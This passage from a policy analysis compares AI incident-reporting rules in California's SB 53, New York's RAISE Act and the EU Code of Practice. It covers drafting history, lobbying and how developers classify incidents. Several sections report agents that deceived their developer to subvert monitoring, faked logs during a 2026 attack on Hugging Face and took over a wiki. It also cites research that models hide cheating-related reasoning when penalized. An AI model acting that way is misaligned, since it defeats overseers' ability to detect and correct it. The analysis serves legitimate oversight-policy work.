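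The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups had objected to several parts of the definitions in July. They said that referring to both a "single incident" and a "scheme, or course of conduct" was contradictory and vastly expanded the bill. The September text kept only the first phrase. The groups also wanted to exclude publicly available information and cases in which the model had not contributed materially to the harm, and the September text includes both exclusions.

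These matches suggest that the trade groups had considerable influence, but others were involved too. Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the Governor's office helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. The public documents don't show who proposed the injury requirement for stolen weights.

The trade groups didn't get everything they asked for. They had argued that a developer can't report incidents involving systems it doesn't control, such as a version of its model that another company has modified, and in September they were still asking to exclude substantially modified models from the developer's duties. They also still called the 15-day deadline inflexible and the $1 million penalty excessive. Anthropic supported the September version, saying in a letter the committee reproduces that the bill would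 formalize practices it and many other frontier developers already followed.

The narrowing weakened one of the committee's reasons for incident reporting. Both committee analyses describe a system that lets officials learn of potential harms and reduce them before they become catastrophes. The July bill fit this description well because it covered thefts that caused no harm and, after the amendments, new dangerous capabilities. The September bill fit it less well because three of its four kinds of incident required harm to have occurred.

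The difference would have mattered for the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Under the July wording, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' behavior if they had deceived it to subvert its monitoring, whether or not this demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk. The attack might also have counted as a loss of control if it had damaged Hugging Face's property. But the bill already had an exception for evaluations, so OpenAI could still have argued that its test was exempt from the deception clause.

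### Why reports moved to Cal OES

The September analysis records that incident reporting moved from the Attorney General to Cal OES but doesn't give a specific reason. Another amendment may partly explain the move. Senator Wiener told a legislative hearing that companies would send risk assessments for models used internally to Cal OES confidentially instead of publishing them, according to a CalMatters transcript. Sending incident reports there too would keep sensitive information in one place. Cal OES is also better suited than a prosecutor's office to coordinating an emergency response.

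The same amendments removed the Attorney General's power to redefine by regulation which developers the bill covered. The California Department of Technology would instead send recommended changes to the legislature.

### What the drafts reveal about the deadlines

The drafting history helps clarify two uncertain points in SB 53's reporting section. The first is whether a developer that makes an emergency report within 24 hours must also file the ordinary report with Cal OES. The committee understood that both were required, writing in its September analysis that developers who had alerted law enforcement "would then still have 15 days" to report to Cal OES. California courts can consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous, though an analysis doesn't bind them.

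The drafts are weaker evidence of what it means to "discover" an incident. In both July and September, the trade groups complained that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days of discovery. They assumed that discovery could come well before an investigation ended. Lawmakers kept the deadline, and the September text let developers amend their reports as they learned more. This suggests that lawmakers didn't expect a company to finish investigating before the 15 days began, but it doesn't establish how much the company has to know by then.

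The Senate approved the Assembly's changes by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### Did California use the EU's Code of Practice?

There is no clear sign that California drew its definition from the EU Code. The July version of SB 53 is dated two days before the European Commission published the final Code, so its drafters could have worked only from earlier drafts. The committee's July analysis names the EU AI Act as an inspiration, but in a passage about which developers the bill should cover. Its discussion of incident reporting cites the working group's report and New York's bill.

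SB 53 and the Code both use the word "exfiltration" for the copying of model weights, and both have a 15-day deadline, although the Code's applies only to some harms. Neither similarity is strong evidence that one text borrowed from the other, because exfiltration is a standard term in computer security and the committee doesn't explain where SB 53's 15 days came from. The four harms in the EU's definition of a serious incident don't appear as a group in any of these versions of SB 53.

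California and the EU were closer on reporting the theft of model weights in July 2025 than they are now. The July bill required developers to report a theft even if it hurt nobody, and the Code arguably does the same through its category for serious cybersecurity breaches. After the Code was published, California added its injury requirement, while the Code kept its breach category.

### What New York changed in December 2025

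Hochul's agreement with the legislature replaced the RAISE Act's "safety incident" with SB 53's "critical safety incident". The table compares New York's two versions, using Gluck's account of the amendments.

| Provision | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act after the amendments | Source of the amended provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Safety incident | Critical safety incident | SB 53 |
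| Scale of harm | At least 100 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion | SB 53 |
| Ordinary deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | Kept from June |
| Standard of knowledge | Reasonable belief is enough | Reasonable belief is enough | Kept from June |
| Imminent danger | No separate deadline | 24 hours | SB 53 |
| Recipient | Attorney General and homeland security division | DFS | New |
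| Reports from the public | No provision | Allowed | SB 53 |
| Developers covered | Over $100 million spent on computing for training | Any frontier developer, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | SB 53 |

New York copied the final version of California's definition, including the conditions for stolen weights and deception that SB 53 did not contain in July. It thus adopted the compromises California's lawmakers had made with the bill's opponents, even though New York's legislature had passed a definition that could cover a theft before anyone was hurt.

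The amendment narrowed New York's law for events that come before harm. Under the June version, a developer would have had to report an escaped agent or a serious failure of its controls if the event provided demonstrable evidence of increased risk. Under the amended version, it must report the same event only if the event fits one of California's four kinds. The attack on Hugging Face would have fitted New York's June definition more easily, for the same reasons that it fitted SB 1047's.

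The amendments broadened the law in other respects. They lowered the number of casualties needed for a risk to count as catastrophic and removed the detailed conditions that applied when another person used a model to cause harm. They also extended the reporting duty to frontier developers with less revenue.

New York kept its 72-hour deadline but slightly changed what starts it. The June version started the 72 hours when a developer learned of an incident or of facts supporting a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The amended law replaces learning of the incident with a "determination" that it has occurred. DFS's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies also counts its 72 hours from a determination, so the drafters may have adapted the language to the agency that would receive the reports. If so, New York took its definition of an incident from California's rules and the new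 wording of its deadline from its own financial regulator's.

The old definition still causes confusion. The "demonstrable evidence" requirement that Gluck's chart wrongly lists for the amended law comes from the June version.

### The reasons given at the time

Hochul's signing announcement said that the law built on California's framework and created a common benchmark for the country's leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind. This is the most direct official explanation for the alignment, but it concerns the law as a whole and doesn't explain why New York gave up its own definition of an incident.

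Before Hochul signed the bill, some observers had expected the two states to align. In October 2025, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, wrote that coordination between California and New York could strengthen their laws against federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) described SB 53 as mirroring New York's bill. The two had the same general approach, since both required safety plans and incident reports, but their incident definitions were quite different at that time.

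AI companies on both sides of the debate over SB 53 also saw a disadvantage in separate state rules. Anthropic wrote in its letter supporting the bill that federal rules would ideally govern frontier AI safety instead of "a patchwork of state regulations", but that the technology wouldn't wait for Congress. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued for a national policy, according to CalMatters. Both statements were about California's bill, so they don't prove that either company asked Hochul to adopt its wording.

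The goal of a common benchmark explains New York's choice of definition better than its choice of deadline. New York could also have adopted California's 15-day deadline, but it kept a deadline of three days, even though trade groups in California had complained that 15 days was too inflexible.

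## Can one company process satisfy all three regimes?

A frontier developer can use one process to find, record and investigate incidents for California, New York and the European Union. It then has to apply the states' definition and the EU's separately, because some events meet only one of them. OpenAI has published a process that works roughly this way. xAI and Meta have published less about how they decide which authorities to inform.

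### From the first alert to the final report

A reporting pipeline covers an event from the first sign of trouble to the last report. Neither state law sets out the steps, so part of this account is inference from the reporting rules. Suppose a developer's engineers use a coding agent internally, and the agent switches off logging on a server.

The developer first has to notice the incident. An automated alert might show a gap in the logs, or an engineer might find the changed setting. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press among the sources that can bring an incident to the company's attention. In the June version of its framework, xAI (2026) adds public comments on the social network X and reports from companies that modify its models or build on them. Outside sources are useful because a model that evades its developer's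 monitoring may be visible only to other people. Outside researchers, for example, discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over the German wiki.

The developer also has to save evidence before its systems overwrite it. Samwald and colleagues explain in the Code's introduction that relevant information is often scattered and may disappear before a company learns of an incident. Signatories therefore need to keep records in advance.

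*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent uses. In the example, the logs would include the agent's commands and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out while working). The documentation would identify the model version and its standing instructions, and the tool information would show why the agent had permission to change the logging settings. The chain of thought might reveal that the agent was only clearing disk space, or that it was hiding its actions, which could bring the event within the deception clause.

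An innocent-looking chain of thought isn't conclusive, because research cited by Ezell and colleagues shows that penalizing models for reasoning about how to cheat can lead them to hide the behavior. The developer also needs a copy of the logs that the agent can't alter, since OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs during the attack on Hugging Face.

Meanwhile, the engineer has to alert people who can contain the agent and decide whether to report. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI describes escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call staff, with coordination across its technical, legal, communications and policy teams. A company subject to the RAISE Act will also need lawyers on call at weekends, because the 72 hours include weekends.

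The lawyers then compare the facts with each definition. The main question in this example is whether the states' deception clause applies, because the gap in the logs has not yet led to any harm the EU's rules cover.

Engineers don't need to make that judgment. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff published by the research organization METR, summarizes the deception clause without the condition about catastrophic risk. The summary is incomplete as law but useful as an instruction to engineers, who can report anything that looks like deception and let someone else decide whether it meets the legal condition.

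The investigation may change the incident's classification after the company files. If the company learns a week later that the agent had used the unmonitored server to break into a customer's network, it also has to consider the Code's breach category. Both states make amendments optional, but a careful company would send corrections to every authority that received the original account, since DFS can share its reports and officials could notice a discrepancy.

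### What the five developers have published

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework that describes how it approaches "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". Kodama and Chen point out that the commitments in these frameworks are legally binding. Each specific step a developer promises therefore carries legal risk, which gives the developer a reason to keep the published description general.

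OpenAI (2026) published its framework on 28 May. The document serves as both the company's frontier AI framework under California's law and the public summary of the safety framework it maintains under the EU Code. An internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan supports the framework, and its definitions cover a broader range of events than the laws require companies to report. Staff assess whether an event is an AI safety incident, determine its severity and investigate it. They then analyze whether it meets the criteria for external reporting under "applicable laws and regulations". That phrase can cover the RAISE Act without any change to the framework.

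This is a documented example of shared detection and investigation followed by a legal check. But OpenAI also has a separate Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan, which may cover some reportable events. A theft of model weights might go to a different team from a case of deception, and an event like the Hugging Face attack could fall under both plans. If the two teams don't compare what they know, the company could identify the theft but miss an injury that makes it reportable.

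OpenAI also plans to take the information for its reports from its "investigation and remediation phase". That fits California's 15-day deadline better than New York's 72-hour one, which may pass before the investigation ends. The framework commits OpenAI to meeting the required deadlines but doesn't explain how it would report with incomplete information.

xAI says it will investigate the causes and effects of critical incidents and, where the law requires a report, give the relevant authorities "a copy of the incident report". It doesn't describe how it decides whether the law requires one. Several of its other steps are optional: xAI "may" revoke users' access, shut down a system or carry out a review after the event. An earlier version, xAI (2025), declared that the framework complied with SB 53, and the 2026 version takes its risk categories from the EU Code. This suggests that the company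 is adapting one document to several laws, though it doesn't establish that one team handles all the reports.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes a "comprehensive global incident response program" that finds incidents from inside and outside the company and reports critical ones "as appropriate". "Global" suggests a shared process, but the description doesn't explain how Meta would check an event against different legal definitions. Meta hasn't signed the Code, so it also has to decide for itself what information an EU report should contain.

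Anthropic introduced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that the framework covers the company's response to safety incidents and will serve for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The announcement doesn't name those requirements or give the steps for filing under each.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found no information about a serious incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so this is weak evidence of what the company does now. By July 2026, all five developers had published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute still criticized the frameworks for sometimes leaving unclear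 who has authority to decide. For incident reporting, it is important to know who can conclude that an event is not reportable and whether anyone reviews that conclusion.

None of these descriptions shows how a single event would be assessed under the California, New York and EU tests. The companies use common documents and make broad reporting commitments, so it is reasonable to infer that each uses a shared process for all three regimes, but no developer describes such a process in those documents.

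In their frameworks, companies use the same terms across jurisdictions. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", but OpenAI and xAI both describe it, in nearly the same words, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. xAI says its risk domains follow the Code. Both companies use this description to assess risks before an incident. If their staff also used it to classify incidents, language associated with the EU's rules would affect what the companies report to California.

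### Which information serves more than one report?

The states require the same four items in an incident report, and the Code requires nine by the final report. The table matches these items by the information a developer has to collect.

| Information | California and New York | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| When the incident happened | Date | Start and end dates, approximate if necessary |
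| What happened | Short, plain statement | Chain of events |
| Harm and affected people | No separate item | Required |
| Model involved | No separate item | Required |
| Evidence of the model's involvement | No separate item | Description of the available material |
| Developer's response | No separate item | Required |
| Recommendations to authorities | No separate item | Required |
| Root cause | No separate item | Required by the final report |
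| Related patterns from monitoring | No separate item | Required by the final report |
| Why the event meets the legal definition | Required | No separate item |
| Whether it involved internal use | Required | No separate item |

Only two of the 11 kinds of information, the timing and the account of what happened, directly meet both the state and EU requirements. The overlap is larger in practice, because most incidents would be hard to describe without mentioning the harm or the model. A developer could use one factual account in every report. The state reports would also need the legal reasons the incident qualifies and the statement about internal use.

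Developers need to take the most care with the legal reasons, because explaining why an event is a serious incident in the EU doesn't complete that part of a California report. If an escaped agent injures someone, the developer has to explain the loss of control and its connection to the injury in the California report. In the EU report, the developer has to establish that the model's involvement led to serious harm to health, whether or not anyone lost control of the model.

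A company has good reasons to keep one internal file but prepare separate reports from it. Sending the full EU report to all three authorities would save some drafting, but it would give state officials much more than they require, including a root cause analysis that might describe a security weakness. The report could also give a state Attorney General evidence for a lawsuit.

### Why a new definition costs more than a new deadline

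Once a developer has the facts of an incident, reporting them to another authority takes little extra work. The developer needs that authority's form, a secure way to submit it and someone responsible for answering questions. A shorter deadline may require faster approval and more staff on call, but a company already needs most of this to meet the Code's two-day deadline and the states' 24-hour emergency rule. New York's 72-hour deadline therefore adds little work when the facts are clear.

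Applying the EU's definition can require a company to collect information that it wouldn't get from monitoring its model for escape attempts. The definition includes serious harm to a person's mental health, which a developer could discover only by learning what happened to someone after they used its model. It also includes infringements of fundamental rights obligations. To identify discrimination by a hiring tool that another company built on its model, the developer may need complaints from applicants, information about how the tool ranks them and a lawyer who knows EU equality law.

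California's deception clause requires different evidence. A developer has to watch how its own models behave during internal work, compare their claims with independent records, and have a way to judge how much a case of deception changes its estimate of catastrophic risk. A company that collected only the information needed for the EU's four harms could miss the deception.

A broader definition doesn't always take more work to apply. Under the July 2025 version of SB 53, a developer could have identified a reportable theft of model weights from its own security logs. The injury requirement in the final version reduces the number of reports but may require more investigation of each theft.

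Deadlines and definitions also affect each other. Seventy-two hours is enough time to report that an agent injured a worker after ignoring an order to stop, but it may not be enough to decide whether an agent's false logs demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Engineers might need to rerun the model, and lawyers might disagree about "materially". If a legislature shortens the deadline for events that are hard to classify, companies will have to report more often on suspicion or accept a greater risk of reporting late.

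These comparisons are based on the wording of the rules, not on data about what companies spend. A start-up without a lawyer on call might find a 72-hour deadline expensive to meet, whereas a large company that already monitors its models closely might spend fairly little on applying a new definition. But most of the cost of a deadline comes from setting up a fast response once, while a definition adds work whenever staff have to look for a new kind of event or decide whether one qualifies.

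### File everywhere, or classify separately?

A developer could avoid some difficult legal judgments by reporting an event to every authority as soon as it met any one of the definitions. It would have to check them all because no single definition is the broadest. The states' definition and the EU's each cover events that the other leaves out.

This design makes the company less likely to miss a report. But the company would also send a hiring discrimination case to Cal OES, which would have to review it. The reporting form includes a question about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which the company could not answer honestly. Too many such reports could delay officials' response to a dangerous incident and make the state's annual summary less informative.

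Over-reporting to the EU also has drawbacks. If a developer told the AI Office about every deceptive act it reported to New York, the Office would learn about risks before they caused harm. But submitting each one as a serious incident under the Code would commit the developer to updates and a final report on events that might not meet the EU's definition. The developer could avoid this by briefing the Office informally, as long as it made clear that the briefing was not a serious incident report.

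Classifying incidents separately under each regime produces fewer irrelevant reports but leaves more room for mistakes. Staff may rely on a summary that omits part of the law. For example, OpenAI's description of systemic risk refers to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property losses, whereas SB 53 also counts serious injuries. OpenAI gives these figures only as an example of the risks it covers, but investigators who used them as a checklist could overlook an event that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody.

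Because California and New York share a definition, a developer can analyze an event once for both states. But if it wrongly decides that an agent's behavior didn't demonstrate enough catastrophic risk, it will probably fail to report in both. A second reviewer who hasn't seen the first conclusion would prevent such mistakes more effectively than a second form.

The best design seems to be for a developer to use one broad internal category to decide what to investigate, report to both states together when the shared definition is met, and apply the EU's definition separately. For an event with a New York connection, it can send the California report by New York's earlier deadline and amend it later. Cal OES would receive some reports well before they were due, but the company would not have to argue about when it "discovered" the incident. In close cases it should lean toward reporting and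 explain its doubts, so that officials can review the incident and set the report aside if they don't need it.

### California's federal alternative

SB 53 provides one way for a company to comply with another rule instead of reporting to California. Under the text on Counsel Stack, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative if it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and its standards for critical safety incident reporting are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The alternative doesn't have to require any report to California.

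A developer that wants to use a designated federal rule must declare this to Cal OES. It then satisfies SB 53's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and it violates SB 53 if it fails to meet that standard. A developer that chose a federal rule with a five-day deadline could therefore violate California law by reporting on the tenth day, even though California's own deadline is 15 days. If a developer chose federal guidance that was otherwise voluntary, failing to meet it would also violate SB 53. The developer can withdraw its declaration, and Cal OES must end a designation if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions.

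Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes three federal proposals from June 2026: a White House executive order on advanced AI, a draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework. Neither a draft bill nor a company's blueprint could qualify under California's clause. The executive order, or agency guidance issued under it, could qualify only if it set strict enough standards for reporting critical safety incidents. Even then, Cal OES would have to adopt a regulation, which SB 53 doesn't oblige it to do.

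The benefit to a developer would be limited because, in AGORA's copy of the law, using the alternative satisfies only "this section", which covers incident reporting. A large developer would still have to publish its framework and send Cal OES summaries of its internal-use risk assessments.

California's clause also covers only California's reporting requirements. New York would have to accept the federal rule under its own legislation, and the EU would still require reports to the AI Office. If the federal rule were mandatory, a designation would spare the developer a duplicate report to Cal OES. If it were voluntary guidance, the developer would exchange California's reporting standard for a federal one, and its lawyers would still have to classify the event for New York and the EU.

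## Do shared reporting processes press later lawmakers to reuse definitions?

A developer that already classifies events under one law has a reason to want the next law to use the same definition. But this can't fully explain why New York adopted California's definition, because Governor Hochul agreed to the wording before any developer had to report under SB 53. Companies may have wanted to avoid costs they expected, but the people who negotiated New York's law say Hochul insisted on California's text. Their accounts are consistent with several motives.

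### The argument and its predictions

The argument has four steps, and it fails if any one of them is false:

1. Developers build a reporting pipeline around the first definition that binds them.
2. A later law with a different definition would make the pipeline more expensive to run.
3. Developers tell lawmakers about this cost.
4. Lawmakers reuse the earlier definition, at least partly because of what developers told them.

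The second step is plausible because a new definition can require a company to look for new kinds of events, whereas a new deadline mostly requires it to work faster. The fourth step is hard to prove because the law would look the same if its drafters had simply copied an earlier one.

Still, the argument predicts more than similar wording. If it is right, lawmakers will reuse a definition only after developers have begun building a process for it, and they will take it from whichever regime already binds those developers, even a foreign one. They will copy definitions more faithfully than deadlines or recipients, because companies can adapt to differences in those more easily. Developers will also ask for the existing definition even when a different one would let them report less. This last prediction helps distinguish developers who want uniform rules from those who want weak ones, because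 lobbyists for either group can complain about a "patchwork" of state laws.

### California passed over the EU's definition

The EU's definition was the first to bind developers. The AI Act's reporting duty began to apply to new models on 2 August 2025, about a month before California's legislature narrowed SB 53's definition.

In a letter to Governor Newsom dated 12 August, OpenAI (2025) recommended that California treat frontier developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI evaluates frontier models. OpenAI had signed the Code and committed to working with CAISI, and it wanted to avoid "duplication and inconsistencies" between state requirements and existing safety frameworks.

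California did not accept the Code as a substitute for its own reporting rules. SB 53 lets developers follow a designated federal rule instead, but has no similar clause for European rules. The bill's September amendments also moved its definition further from the Code's by making theft of model weights reportable only if it results in death or injury.

This counts against the argument, though not decisively. California's lawmakers had already defined their four kinds of incident before the Commission published the final Code, and few companies could have had a tested EU process by September. OpenAI also asked for an exemption rather than the EU's wording. A company saves more if a state accepts its existing report than if the state requires a second one with the same definition. Compliance costs may therefore lead companies to ask for exemptions first, and for matching definitions only if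 they are refused.

### New York acted before California's duty began

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53's reporting duty took effect. No California reporting process could yet have been handling mandatory reports, so the argument in its original form does not hold for New York.

A version of this explanation based on expected costs fits the evidence better. Developers had known California's final wording since September and were preparing for it, and Anthropic published its compliance framework in December. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), technology lobbyists argued for uniform state bills to give the industry certainty, and won changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53. On the day Hochul signed, the trade group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as a step toward "clearer expectations for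 companies operating across state lines". These statements are about uniformity in general and don't mention the cost of a second incident definition.

New York's earlier bill is a reason to doubt that shared reporting processes press lawmakers to reuse definitions. The definition its legislature passed in June 2025 closely followed California's SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed, so nobody had built a reporting process for it. By December, New York had borrowed from California a second time, and that definition had no working reporting process either.

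The prediction about deadlines seems to hold, since New York took California's definition but kept its own 72-hour deadline and sent reports to its own agency. However, the negotiations over New York's law make this weaker evidence. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the governor's opening proposal copied nearly all of SB 53, including the 15-day deadline. The proposal required a report only when an incident had definitely happened. Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable belief standard, and secured the new office.

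New York's mixture of rules therefore came from a negotiation, and nobody appears to have designed it to spare companies the more expensive kind of change. Hochul may have given way on the deadline because companies cared less about it, but the published accounts don't explain why she did so while holding firm on the definition.

### Copying, bargaining, preemption and lobbying

Copying is the explanation that needs the fewest assumptions. Hochul had until 20 December to sign or veto the bill, and SB 53 was a finished text that another large state had just enacted. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news organization, calculated that New York could change its incident definition by copying 12 lines, and that the provisions New York took over matched California's text by about 95 percent. The borrowing extended well beyond incidents to safety frameworks and transparency reports, where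 Gluck shows that the two laws have nearly identical requirements. Companies benefit from those similarities too, so wholesale copying doesn't rule out compliance costs as a motive, but it gives no sign that lawmakers gave the incident definition special attention.

The governor's bargaining power explains how the copied text became law. A New York governor can wait until the end of the year to act on a bill and meanwhile negotiate changes that the legislature passes later. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act with Assembly Member Alex Bores, told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's staff had insisted on following California and that the sponsors could not persuade them otherwise. Gounardes's office had wanted every theft of model weights to be reportable, to close what it saw as a loophole in California's law.

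Gounardes was directly involved, so his account is the best evidence of what happened, but it doesn't show why Hochul wanted California's text.

Fear of federal preemption may have been one reason New York adopted SB 53's definition. About a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, an article for Transformer, noted that some people had proposed SB 53 as the basis for a national standard. A New York law with the same wording would have been harder to attack as part of a patchwork of state laws. But Hochul's public explanation of the act mentioned a common benchmark and did not say that she had changed the definition to avoid preemption.

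Lobbying may have mattered more, but support for California's text could come either from a company that wants to use one process in both states or from an investor that wants less regulation. Leading the Future, a political action committee funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others, had raised more than $100 million. Its advertisement attacking Bores described the RAISE Act as "creating a chaotic patchwork of state rules". Gounardes said he felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations. Most start-ups have no reporting process, so pressure from their investors looks more like opposition to regulation than concern about a second definition.

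One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources guessed that the committee had "scared" Hochul. A spokesperson for the governor replied that campaign donations have no effect on government decisions. Donors on the other side were active too. A fundraiser that Bores co-hosted had raised nearly $250,000 for Hochul's campaign.

Lapowsky's sources also said that Hochul's rewrite went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and that the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's. If this is right, the governor adopted more of California's text than the local industry group wanted, and its members' compliance costs would not easily explain that choice. There is reason for some caution, because the sources were unhappy with the rewrite and Tech:NYC declined to comment. The claim also conflicts a little with Axios' account of lobbyists seeking uniformity, though other companies may have wanted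 more uniformity than Tech:NYC did.

On this evidence, the best explanation for New York's definition is that the governor had a ready-made text and a strong negotiating position. She probably heard expected compliance costs given as one reason to choose that text, but there is no good basis for ranking them above her other likely motives.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for

OpenAI has made the third step of the argument explicit since New York acted. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, calls the company's strategy "reverse federalism" and told Politico that OpenAI was trying to get large states to "mirror each other" and so create a national standard in practice. His company post of 15 July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), lists reporting of serious safety incidents as one of the core elements on which states should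 align. He warns that a patchwork would be hard for regulators to enforce and would divert developers' resources from safety, especially at small companies.

Lehane's post supports the claim that developers press for compatible rules, but he doesn't ask states to copy a particular incident definition, and he accepts that state laws "will not all be identical". He describes California and New York as early successes, but OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. If so, the strategy can't have produced California's definition.

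Illinois fits the argument better because Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, six months after California's reporting duty began. Dunne (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing scope, definitions and core obligations. OpenAI wrote in the Daily Herald that it had engaged with Illinois policymakers while they worked on the bill. A reporting process already in use could have influenced this law, although its drafters also had two similar statutes to copy.

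On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it said the law should require developers to monitor models for "potential serious incidents" during training and evaluation. The company meant conduct that could get around another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That description closely matches the attack on Hugging Face and does not require death or injury. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

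The request is for a monitoring duty, so it would not necessarily change what counts as a critical safety incident. But it would add a new category of event to California's law, which would then differ from New York's and Illinois's laws until those states made the same change. A company that mainly wanted to keep its current process would have little reason to propose this.

The proposal makes more sense if a developer wants the law to match its current process. OpenAI had tightened its controls after the attack, which it said required "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research. Competitors might still have to pay for similar changes. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura argued that the extra expense could create a regulatory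 "moat" around established developers, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI had told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not.

If that is OpenAI's motive, shared processes could lead lawmakers to replace definitions as well as reuse them. A developer that had improved its monitoring might support a broader definition, as long as every state adopted it. The August post is limited evidence for this, because OpenAI also had a damaged reputation to repair. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who had followed OpenAI's earlier conduct on SB 53, found the company's claim to support the law "a little funny" but welcomed its specific request.

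OpenAI endorsed four more California bills on 9 September, none of which concerns the definition of an incident. Forkast (2026) describes them as covering independent risk assessments, standards for AI auditors, child safety and biological threats.

Anthropic puts less emphasis on states copying one another. It would prefer federal rules but supported SB 53 in their absence. The San Francisco Public Press calls Anthropic the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, and found that it had spent $200,000 on lobbying to influence the bill. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed Illinois's bill despite opposition from technology trade groups.

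Illinois added a requirement for independent audits that California and New York don't have. Two developers with existing processes endorsed the legislation anyway, so they were willing to accept a costly difference between states. Transformer infers from the endorsements that the companies don't expect compliance to be onerous. This weakens the second step of the argument, at least for large developers. It doesn't show how costly a new incident definition would be, because Illinois didn't require a very different one.

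### Which definitions have twenty other jurisdictions used?

If shared reporting processes were pressing lawmakers everywhere toward the same definition, that definition should have begun to appear outside the United States. The best available check is *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Schwab and colleagues chose places that have no frontier developer but still influence how companies use frontier models.

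Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and government websites between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They read the original texts, did not use news reports or commentary as sources, and recorded individual provisions instead of whole laws. They recorded a "confirmed absence" only when a completed search had found no relevant provision. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. AI models helped extract much of the material.

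Of the 105 records the researchers assigned to serious incident reporting, 27 are provisions that impose or recommend some form of reporting and 78 are confirmed absences. Some jurisdictions have more than one recorded absence. Ten jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, though two of them, France and Germany, have one that comes from EU law. Nine of the 27 provisions concern companies that provide AI models or systems, and only three of those, all from the EU, are binding and in force.

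None of these jurisdictions appears to have adopted California's definition. Schwab and colleagues write that SB 53's terms and computing threshold have "no counterpart in the instruments mapped here". It is harder to say how many followed the EU or the OECD. The researchers used the OECD's definition of a serious incident to decide which provisions to count, so every provision they counted had to concern at least one of the OECD's harms, whether or not its drafters copied the OECD. The method would also have excluded any duty to report deception that caused no harm, the most distinctive part of California's definition.

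Lawmakers and regulators who did borrow mostly used what their own agencies already had. Eight provisions send AI reports through older systems for financial crime, cyber incidents, data or health breaches, or online safety. In South Korea, for example, financial companies report AI incidents through the financial supervisor's existing system. India's computer emergency response team added AI-assisted attacks to the events that organizations must report to it within six hours.

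These cases suggest that regulators' processes, as well as companies', can lead to definitions being reused. An agency already has forms, staff and a list of events it understands, so adding AI to that list is easier than starting again. But the old list may not fit AI. Schwab and colleagues point out that an AI failure might not trigger any reporting duty if it caused no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction.

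The study is a limited test of pressure from developers, because most of these rules apply to banks, public bodies or companies that use AI, and frontier developers had little reason to object to them. Scholars disagree about how much pressure to expect. Schwab and colleagues summarize Christoph's argument that companies can cheaply vary their paperwork between markets because the expensive part, the model, stays the same. By contrast, Iradukunda argues that the EU Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so signatories would find it cheaper to follow them worldwide.

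Both views can be right about incident reporting. A developer can write different reports for different governments at little cost, as Christoph's argument implies, but it would not want to build separate systems to monitor the same model. Pressure for uniform rules should therefore be stronger where a definition determines what the company must monitor than where it determines only which events the company must report.

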